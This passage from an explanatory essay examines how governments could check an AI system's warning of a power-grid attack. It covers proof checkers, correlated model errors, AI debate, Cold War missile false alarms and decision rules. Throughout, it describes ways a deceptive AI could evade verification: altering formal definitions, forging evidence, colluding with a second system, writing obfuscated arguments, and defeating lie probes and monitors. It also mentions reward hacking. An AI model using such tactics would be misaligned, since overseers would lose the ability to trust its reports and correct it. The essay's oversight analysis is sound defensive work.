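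People disagree about what to conclude from this about independent checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compares such checkers to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs and that an up-to-date version of the checker nanoda would have rejected it. Both points are fair. A second checker makes an accidental error much less likely to pass, but a superintelligence could look for bugs in every checker it expected people to use. The engineers could make this harder by choosing checkers at random after the claimant has submitted its proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers for Lean.

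Breitner also supervised the development of con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both the program and the proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the software that turns it into a running program. A second version in another programming language reduces that risk. The proof also assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, and the official kernel checked the proof, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in older tools. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

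Even a perfect checker would certify only the statement in the code, which may not be the intended one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this quickly. Such an error would be much harder to spot in the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry that the company Axiom has put into Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the most intricate ones.

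Xena treats the proof's existence as the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if the only worry is an honest mistake, since a botched definition would often make the theorem false and impossible to prove. It protects less well against a deceiver, which could alter a definition to make the theorem easier to prove.

Once a theorem about numbers is stated correctly, there is nothing left to check, but with a theorem about a model grid, engineers still have to compare the model with the real grid. That is harder than comparing a formal definition with a textbook, because they may have no agreed description of how every protective device behaves.

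Formal proof may be most useful to the governments for checking the claimant's isolation software, since Lean was originally meant for proving that programs work as intended. The claimant could supply a proof that its software only ever opens the circuit breakers on a given list. The engineers would then need to study the list and the definition of "only ever opens" instead of the whole program. If the definition covered commands to breakers but not messages to other computers, the software could satisfy it and still send the claimant the access codes for the grid.

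### Systems that are both accurate and trusted

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under strict definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. This result limits how far the governments could rely on a system's word without a proof.

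In its simplest form, the proof uses a program that queries the system about whether the program will eventually stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer yes, because that would make its answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can prove this, but the system itself can only give no answer or a false one.

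The theorem has little bearing on the grid warning. Under this definition, a system falls short of human level if it fails on a single contrived problem, even if it surpasses people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may allow all three properties together. The theorem also assumes that every answer the system gives is correct, so it doesn't show that such a system's answers are unreliable. An accurate system could decline to answer the question about the program and still be right about the attack.

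## Asking other AI systems

When the engineers cannot check part of the warning themselves, they can ask another AI system about it. It could repeat the claimant's analysis and report whether it reaches the same conclusion. It could look for a refutation, such as a log entry showing that the supposed weapon is an old maintenance program. It could also explain the claimant's argument in familiar terms and point out the steps that the rest depends on.

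If the second system finds the log entry, the engineers can read it themselves, so the system's motives hardly matter as long as it could not have altered the log. An explanation requires more trust, because a dishonest system could explain the sound steps and leave out the weak one. If the system only reports that it agrees with the claimant, the value of its opinion depends on how often the two systems would be wrong together.

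### Makers, data and errors

Two AI systems have independent makers if different organisations built them, and independent data if they learned from different material and examined different evidence for the warning. Their errors are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. Independent errors make agreement between the systems valuable, but neither different makers nor different data guarantee that errors will be independent.

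Different companies may train their models on much the same public text, or build on a common component without announcing it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Observers with separate data can also make the same mistake. Two astronomers with their own telescopes would both have inferred the nonexistent planet Vulcan from Mercury's orbit, because both would have relied on Newton's theory of gravity.

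Error correlation measures how far two systems make the same mistakes on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. If σ² is the variance of each forecaster's error, the variance of their average error is:

(σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With independent errors it would be σ² ÷ *n*. The group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

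effective number of witnesses = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of forecasters is *n* when *r* is 0 and 1 when *r* is 1. For any value of *r* in between, adding forecasters cannot raise the effective number above 1/*r*.

Spiro also found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on the 568 forecasting questions. By the formula, the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand models with the same correlation would count as about 1.3. Spiro says the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5.

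The models were old when Spiro published the results in 2026, and newer ones may be more similar to each other or less. The measure also overstates how similar the models' judgments are, because it counts every surprising outcome as an error by every model. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their measured errors are identical on every toss, though neither has made a mistake.

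Questions with settled answers avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues tested models on one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the probabilities models assign to each option.

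The questions may explain part of this trend. Accurate models get the easy ones right, so their remaining errors may be on questions with one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. But if the trend is real and continues, the systems best able to follow the claimant's reasoning will also be the most likely to repeat its mistakes.

Similar systems also tend to approve of each other's work. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

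### What agreement adds to the warning

For a yes-or-no claim, the engineers need to know how often both systems would accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the systems accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between these errors is *r*, the rate of false agreement is:

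*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *r*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the overlap from shared weaknesses. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, reading their judgments from their answers and with probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. Choosing a second system from a different company therefore helped little, because these models made many errors and would often have been wrong together by chance.

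False alarms about the grids are much rarer, so correlation matters far more. If each system raises a false alarm in 1 month in 1,000, independent false alarms would coincide in only 1 month in a million. When the two error rates are equal and very small, the chance that the second system repeats one of the claimant's false alarms is roughly *r*, the correlation between their errors.

The table applies this to the numerical example, assuming that the second system is honest, gathers its own data, and confirms 95% of the real threats the claimant reports, or about 90 of the 95. Such a system would confirm almost none of the 500 lies.

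| Error correlation | Honest false alarms confirmed, out of 990 | Probability of a threat if the second system confirms the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.26 | 258 | 26% |
| 0.36 | 357 | 20% |
| 0.77 | 763 | 11% |

The correlations in the lower rows come from trivia, reasoning and forecasting questions, and nobody has measured the correlation for questions about attacks on power grids. But even a correlation of 0.1, which is at the low end for human forecasters, would lower the probability that the claim is true when the systems agree from near certainty to about an even chance.

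The second system's data matters just as much. If it saw only records that the claimant supplied, a deceiver could fool it with forgeries. Even with a correlation of 0, the 500 lies would go undetected and the probability of a threat would be about 15%.

Disagreement is more reliably informative than agreement. If the second system examined its own data and did not confirm the warning, the probability of a threat would fall from 6% to between 0.3% and 0.7% across all the correlations in the table. This assumes that the second system would detect 95% of real threats.

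Asking many AI systems helps less than it would if their answers were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges, by the formula for effective witnesses.

The engineers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the cases in which two models agreed on a wrong answer, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, both models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. A superintelligence would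 probably contradict itself very rarely, so the test would reveal little about it.

### Debate

A second AI system may be more useful as an opponent of the first than as another voter. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer if they think it is right.

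The judge does not need to examine every argument, because the systems choose which point to dispute. Suppose the claimant produces a proof thousands of pages long. Its opponent has to name the first faulty step, and the claimant defends that step by citing the earlier results it rests on. They continue until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to assess. The judge may be able to see that a conclusion follows from three statements without understanding every term in them. If the opponent loses, it cannot move on to another step, because it has already said where the first error is.

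Debate can also settle some claims about outside facts that a single system cannot prove efficiently. In the previous section, engineers who inspected 100 of 1,000 circuit breakers had a 90% chance of missing the one that made the claimant's "odd number open" false. With an opponent that knows the breakers' positions, they need to inspect only one:

1. The claimant states whether the number of open breakers is odd or even in each half of the list.
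2. The opponent says which half the claimant has wrong.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half until one breaker remains.
4. An engineer inspects that breaker.

Ten rounds are enough to narrow 1,000 breakers to one. If the original claim was false, the claim about at least one half must be wrong at every stage, so a truthful opponent can trace the error to a single breaker. If the original claim was true, a truthful claimant can defend it at every stage, and the inspection proves the opponent wrong. The engineers do not need to know in advance which system is truthful.

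*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) generalised this idea. It treats human judgments, search results and sensor readings as outside facts that the debaters and the judge can consult. Under suitable assumptions, a debate can verify a computation that uses such facts while the judge looks up only a fixed number of them, however long the computation is. In these protocols, the honest debater needs little more computing power than the computation itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, whereas in the original theory it might have needed an impractical amount.

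A debate between AI systems still depends on the relevant facts being available. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the result. A debate about whether the attackers will carry out their plan on day thirty has the same problem. The debaters could narrow it to whether one intercepted message is genuine, but if no one can check the message, the judge has to decide which system to believe.

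### What debate assumes

Debate requires the two systems to have opposed incentives. Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both for honesty because the judge has no independent way to recognise it, so the systems could collude by making false statements that are consistent with each other. In the grid case, two systems that both stood to gain from the transfer of control would have little reason to expose each other, whatever the rules of the debate.

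The debaters must also be roughly equal in ability, since a much stronger system might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model, which makes them equal but also gives them the same blind spots. A copy with a reason to oppose the claimant might expose the claimant's lies, but neither copy would mention the forgotten maintenance program if neither could recognise it. In the numerical example, a debate that exposed every lie but no honest mistakes would raise the probability of a threat to just under 9%, no higher than a perfect lie detector would.

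The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues weakens the requirement that both sides be equally able, because the honest side can win with much less computing power than the liar. But the honest side must carry out the reasoning in steps that people could check if they had enough time. A superintelligence might reach its conclusion in a way that nobody could break into such steps.

Finally, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether this holds in a particular setting. One reason to expect it to hold is that a lie has to fit every fact the opponent might mention. In an informal version of the game, two people see a photograph that is hidden from the judge. One truthfully says it shows a cat and points to a green eye. The other says it shows a dog and the green spot is a blade of grass. The first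 replies that grass would continue above and below the spot, and can reveal a pixel there to prove it doesn't.

A dishonest system may instead write an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but cannot find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The system might divide its case into thousands of plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent could truthfully call the conclusion suspicious, but would lose if the judge required it to name the faulty step.

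Chen and colleagues find the need for one truthful debater especially worrying, so they designed their protocol for a single system. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) likewise covers only conclusions that still hold if a few facts are wrong. Debate can in theory handle fragile conclusions, such as the one about the circuit breakers, but only if someone can supply a truthful opponent.

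### Experiments with human and AI judges

In the earliest experiment, Irving and colleagues gave two AI debaters an image of a handwritten digit and let them reveal six pixels to an AI judge, with one debater assigned to lie. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%. The governments should therefore make the claimant commit to a specific account of the attack before the opponent replies.

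*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on less familiar material. In its experiments, 507 human judges in five conditions chose between a true and a false statement about scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

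The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered the judges' questions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Because the judges in the debate condition started 10 percentage points lower, the difference of about 9 points between the final scores is a more cautious measure of debate's advantage than the 16-point rise.

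A judge who is right 57.6% of the time provides only weak evidence. If such a judge were equally accurate about true and false claims, a verdict for the claimant would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.576 ÷ 0.424) and raise the probability of a threat from 6% to about 8%. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A favourable verdict from such a group would raise the probability from 6% to about 11%. Engineers who had days to question the debaters and test their claims might do considerably better than members of the public reading short transcripts.

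Discussion after the debate did not make the judges more accurate, and it could make AI judges less accurate. In groups of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected wrong ones. In groups of different models, the opposite happened. The ministers might do better to vote separately after hearing the debate than to talk until they agree.

AI judges working alone had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could have been due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain than the human judges. Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments found clearer benefits when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information, debate did not consistently beat asking the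 judge directly. The grid engineers lack some of the claimant's data and cannot follow all of its reasoning, so they would be in both positions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for conditions that predict when debate works. One AI system proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, another copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, the judge scored better with the criticism than with the proposer alone, mainly because the criticism helped it reject wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them.

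A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further replies made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that the governments could ask for one independent critique of each part of the warning and spend the rest of the thirty days testing the objections.

Elasky and colleagues summarise research by Engels and others on four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. Success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system's ability increased, although debate did best at a given gap in ability. The gap between people and a superintelligence would be larger than any these experiments covered.

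Cooperation can work better than debate if both systems are honest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two AI advisers to look for the premise or step that caused their disagreement. Either adviser could change its position. Weaker AI judges then chose the right answer to expert-level questions 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method could help engineers find where two analyses of the grid data diverge. But it assumes that neither adviser is trying to deceive anyone, and Jiang and colleagues warn that the two may settle on the same wrong answer.

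### The dilemma of the second system

A second AI system much weaker than the claimant may miss a flaw in the claimant's argument, so the claimant seems able to evade its check. A system of equal ability may share the claimant's errors or aims, so people seem to have no reason to trust its verdict.

In the numerical example, if a weaker system that would detect only 5% of the real threats the claimant reports found no sign of an attack, the probability of a threat would fall only from 6.0% to 5.7%. Suppose instead that an equally capable system makes mistakes entirely independent of the claimant's, but there is a 10% chance that it shares a deceptive claimant's aims and would support its lies. If it confirmed the warning, the probability of a threat would be about 64%, compared with 98% if the governments could rule out shared aims.

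One reply is that criticising an argument is a different task from producing it. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic and the proposer were the same model, yet the critic noticed some of the proposer's mistakes. A system assigned to find faults can therefore catch errors that an equally capable system missed. A weaker system may also find a flaw it could not have avoided itself, as a reviewer can catch a bug in a program they could not have written.

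Systems trained differently may make less similar errors. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's answers when the two made different mistakes, which suggests that a weaker system can have information a stronger one lacks. Gorbett and colleagues' results show that choosing a model from a different family does not ensure different mistakes. Before an emergency, the governments could test several systems on past grid incidents whose causes engineers have established, and choose an accurate one whose mistakes overlap least with the claimant's. The test would be a less certain guide to how the system would perform in an unprecedented attack, for the same reason that a record on small questions may not carry over to large ones.

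Developers could also reward the second system only when engineers confirmed a flaw it found in the claim, so that it would gain nothing by agreeing with the claimant. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others in which training through debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns rewards by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. They also cite a study in which debaters trained on mathematics learned to exploit the judge. A critic rewarded for objections may invent some, even against a true warning, so the engineers would have to test each objection and ignore how many there were.

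They could measure how good the critic is by planting errors in analyses of past incidents and counting how many it finds. As with testing the probe on known lies, the critic would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. But people would have designed those errors, and the claimant might make or conceal mistakes that no person would think to plant. If the critic found nothing wrong with the warning, its score on the planted errors would therefore overstate how strongly that result supports the warning.

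## Acting before the check is complete

The governments cannot spend the whole warning period checking the claim about the grids, because they also need time to isolate them. If isolation takes ten days, they must decide by day twenty. By then the engineers could inspect 21 control units, run a probe that was already trained and tested, and ask a second AI system for a critique, but they could not build up a useful record of the claimant's forecasts.

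The deadline also comes from the claimant, so the governments have to check it too. A deceiver benefits from a short deadline because it rules out the slower tests. Suppose that half of real threats and half of honest false alarms come with thirty days' notice or less, while a deceiver always names a deadline that short. A short deadline alone then lowers the probability of a real threat from 6% to about 4.6% and raises the probability that the claimant is a deceiver from 32% to 48%.

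The engineers can ask what evidence supports the date. A timer in harmful code would be good evidence if the claimant could not have planted it, but an intercepted message naming the day is easy to forge. They can also find out when the claimant first knew about the attack. If its written reasoning shows that it identified the attack two months before it warned anyone, its delay caused the rush.

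### The missile alarms of 1979 and 1983

Officers watching for nuclear missiles during the Cold War had much less time, but they did not have to take the deadline on trust. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) puts the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account in which the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

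On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, and the system automatically sent it to other command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error in a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The operators could not immediately tell that the attack was false. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars that detect launches were working normally and showed nothing. Other command posts received some of the satellite and radar data directly, and officers there noticed the discrepancy within a minute.

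Brown wrote that officials had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, reports that missile crews did and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown was closer to the events, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

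If the officers had believed the display, the next step would have been a conference with the president. The American war plan included an option to launch missiles before the attacking ones landed. That autumn William Odom, a White House military aide, argued against using it. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough".

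Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later recalled that Odom woke him at three in the morning during one false alarm and then reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 history dates this call to November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), updated after the release of more documents, dates it to another false alarm on 3 June 1980.

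The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that ground radars gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. They think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system registered as missile exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a note published with a reprint of the article, says he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess.

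Petrov had some grounds for his guess. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that his crew checked the satellites' visual picture and could not confirm a launch. This second source was weaker than the one in 1979 because it came from the same satellites as the alarm. Petrov also knew the system was new and unreliable, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

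Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would at most have sent a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Soviet leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025).

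The Soviet Union could wait because it planned to retaliate with whatever survived. Podvig cites a document based on the assumption that only about 15% of Soviet mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets. The governments in the grid case can also make waiting less dangerous by putting generators and fuel in hospitals and water works, so that fewer people die if the decision comes late.

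Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would be a poor defence against a deceptive superintelligence, which would know what people expect an attack to look like. The 1979 alarm is a closer comparison because people had designed the false attack to be realistic. Data that had not passed through the faulty display showed that the attack was false.

### Combining the checks

Suppose the engineers complete two checks before day twenty. In the first, their probe classifies the warning as honest. The probe is as accurate as it was on the two denials of a hidden goal, flagging 94% of lies and 3% of honest statements. In the second, they look for innocent explanations of the claimant's evidence, such as the forgotten maintenance program, and would miss only 1 honest mistake in 100. Every true warning passes this second check, but so does every lie, because a deceiver can forge the evidence.

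Starting from the same million months as before, the warnings that pass both checks are:

true warnings: 95 × 0.97 ≈ 92

honest mistakes: 990 × 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 9.6

lies: 500 × 0.06 = 30

| | Warning alone | Probe reads "honest" | Evidence also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | 6% | 8.5% | 70% |
| The claimant is deceiving | 32% | 3% | 23% |
| The claimant is mistaken | 62% | 89% | 7% |

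The second check alone would have raised the probability of a threat only to about 16%. The two checks together raise it much further because the probe removes most of the lies and the evidence removes most of the mistakes. In the last column, the chance of deception rises from 3% to 23% even though the number of lies is still 30, because most of the other false warnings are gone.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks fail independently. This assumption matters little for these two checks, since the example already lets every lie past the second, but it matters a great deal if the governments add a check that catches some deceivers. Suppose they add a network monitor that never supports an honest mistake and that a deceiver can falsify 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, 3 of the 30 lies remain and the probability of a threat rises to 97%. If every deceiver that can fool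 the probe can also falsify the monitor, all 30 remain and the probability is 75%. The second figure is safer to use for a superintelligence, because the same ability could defeat both checks.

The result is also sensitive to the probe's accuracy. If the probe caught only 2% of the lies, the 70% would fall to about 16%.

### When to act

The governments do not have to be sure that the threat is real before they act. A simple rule compares what a measure is expected to save with what it is expected to cost:

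act if P(threat) × loss averted > expected cost

Suppose the engineers could disconnect the grids' remote controls for thirty days and operate the substations by hand. This would cause a loss of 10 units, but would avert a loss of 800 if the attack is real. Disconnecting is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 10 ÷ 800, or 1.25%. Given the warning alone, that probability is 6%, so the expected saving is 48 units, nearly five times the loss from disconnecting.

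The 800 units should be reduced to account for uncertainty about the other parts of the warning. If ministers are only 80% sure of the date, 80% sure that existing safeguards will fail and 80% sure that the measure will work, the expected saving from a real threat falls to about 410 units. The threshold then rises to 2.4%, still well below 6%.

Now suppose the claimant asks for lasting control of the grids. This would avert the same 800 units, but it would cost 5,000 if the claimant is deceiving, because the governments might never get control back. Assume, generously, that it costs nothing if the claimant is sincere. Even after both checks, the sums are:

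expected saving: 0.70 × 800 = 560

expected cost: 0.23 × 5,000 = 1,150

Handing over control would make sense only if a threat were more than 6.25 times as probable as deception, and after the two checks it is about three times as probable. If the engineers' own measure would avert the same loss, handing over control would have no added benefit, however probable the threat.

If the governments start with a temporary measure, they also don't have to wait for the remaining checks. If the probe later reads "lying", the probability of a threat falls to 0.6%, below the threshold, and the engineers can reconnect the controls.

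A temporary measure becomes expensive if governments keep renewing it. If the attackers can wait, governments would have to keep renewing this one, and five months of manual operation would cost 50 units, more than the 48 the measure was expected to save. The governments should therefore use the first month to remove the danger, for example by replacing the faulty software in the control units.

### Who chooses the measure

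Following the claimant's recommendation may itself cause harm. Suppose the claimant proposes a form of isolation that looks no more disruptive than the engineers' measure but, if the claimant is deceptive, is designed to do 800 units of damage. When the warning is the only evidence, deception is about five times as probable as a threat. The expected damage is about 250 units, compared with an expected saving of 48. People should therefore choose the measure themselves, preferably from plans that engineers wrote before the warning. They should prefer measures that are useful even if the warning is false, as the move to post-quantum encryption was in 2026.

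Leaving a decision to humans offers less protection if a deceiver can predict what they will choose. In June 1980 the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, was instructed to alert its bombers on any indication of an attack. On 3 June a faulty chip began writing twos instead of zeros in routine messages from NORAD, and a display showed 2 missiles and then 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller ordered the crews to board and start their engines. Anyone able to put false numbers on that display could have produced the same response. Hart and Goldwater report that the command later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check the display against data directly from the sensors before acting.

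The bomber crews soon shut their engines down, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) calls starting them arguably a reversible step that could not escalate the situation by itself. Other parts of the response were harder to stop. NORAD judged the data false at 2:40, but officers called a higher-level conference at 2:49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Their alert continued for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference. A reversible measure therefore needs a rule for ending it and someone with the authority to apply that rule.

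Other people may also react before the measure ends. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters later asked whether a false alert might alarm Soviet officers and set off a chain reaction, an American official could not promise that it wouldn't. Similarly, attackers who saw the engineers disconnecting the remote controls might strike at once, and the governments could not undo that attack by reconnecting the controls.

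### When the stakes grow faster than the doubt

A claimant could exploit the decision rule by exaggerating the loss. If it tripled its estimate to 2,400 units, the expected saving after both checks would rise to 1,680 and handing over control would look worthwhile, even though neither the attack nor the evidence had changed. The governments should therefore estimate the loss themselves, using what they know about past blackouts.

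Philosophers study an extreme version of this problem called Pascal's mugging. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. Even with three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

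The threat is troubling because some theories of reasoning give a hypothesis a lower prior probability the longer its shortest description is. Adding an arrow to the number of lives lengthens the description by one symbol, so the probability falls only a little while the number becomes vastly larger. Someone who decided by multiplying the probability by the number of lives would therefore always pay.

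Bostrom (2009) shows in *Pascal's mugging* that the problem can arise without infinite values or a threat. His Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that a mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

One reply is that belief should fall as the promise grows. Before the magic comes up, Bostrom's Pascal says he is much less likely to get back 20,000 livres than 100. Laplace gave a similar answer to witnesses who promise endless happiness. If the probability of a threat to *N* people is at most *k*/*N* for some fixed *k*, the expected number of deaths cannot exceed *k*, however large *N* is. But *Pascal's Muggle*, a later post, points out that such tiny priors would also outweigh overwhelming evidence. If the stranger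 snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared, someone who had assigned a small enough prior to his claim would still have to call him a fraud.

Another reply is that paying might cause the deaths instead of preventing them. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post argued that the two possibilities cancel, while others answered that people carry out their threats more often than they do the opposite. In the grid case, handing over control carries a definite danger, because a deceiver with control of the grids might cause a catastrophe as large as any it describes. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the governments should compare their probabilities. When they have only the warning, deception is far more probable than a real threat, so they should refuse. After both checks, a real threat is more probable, so this reply no longer justifies refusing.

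A commenter on the post gave a more practical reason to refuse. Anybody can control a person who gives in to any threat with a big enough number in it, and others will soon find out. A government that handed over control whenever an AI system mentioned human extinction would invite more such claims.

The simplest policy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, or to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can count. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way out has a price. A theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of these features:

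- it is reckless, and gives up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of an enormous gain
- it is timid, and may pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk
- it is non-transitive, so it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines arguments for the first option, including the view that people should make significant sacrifices to slightly lower the chance of extreme disaster. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) rejects the choice, arguing that people can set the theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox. This fits how most people would treat the mugger, but it leaves open where the theory stops being reliable.

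The governments don't need to resolve this dispute to decide on the temporary measure. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. By ordinary standards, a 6% chance of losing 800 units justifies spending 10. But the governments should be suspicious when the case for lasting control depends on a loss that only the claimant can estimate.

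### The price of repeated false alarms

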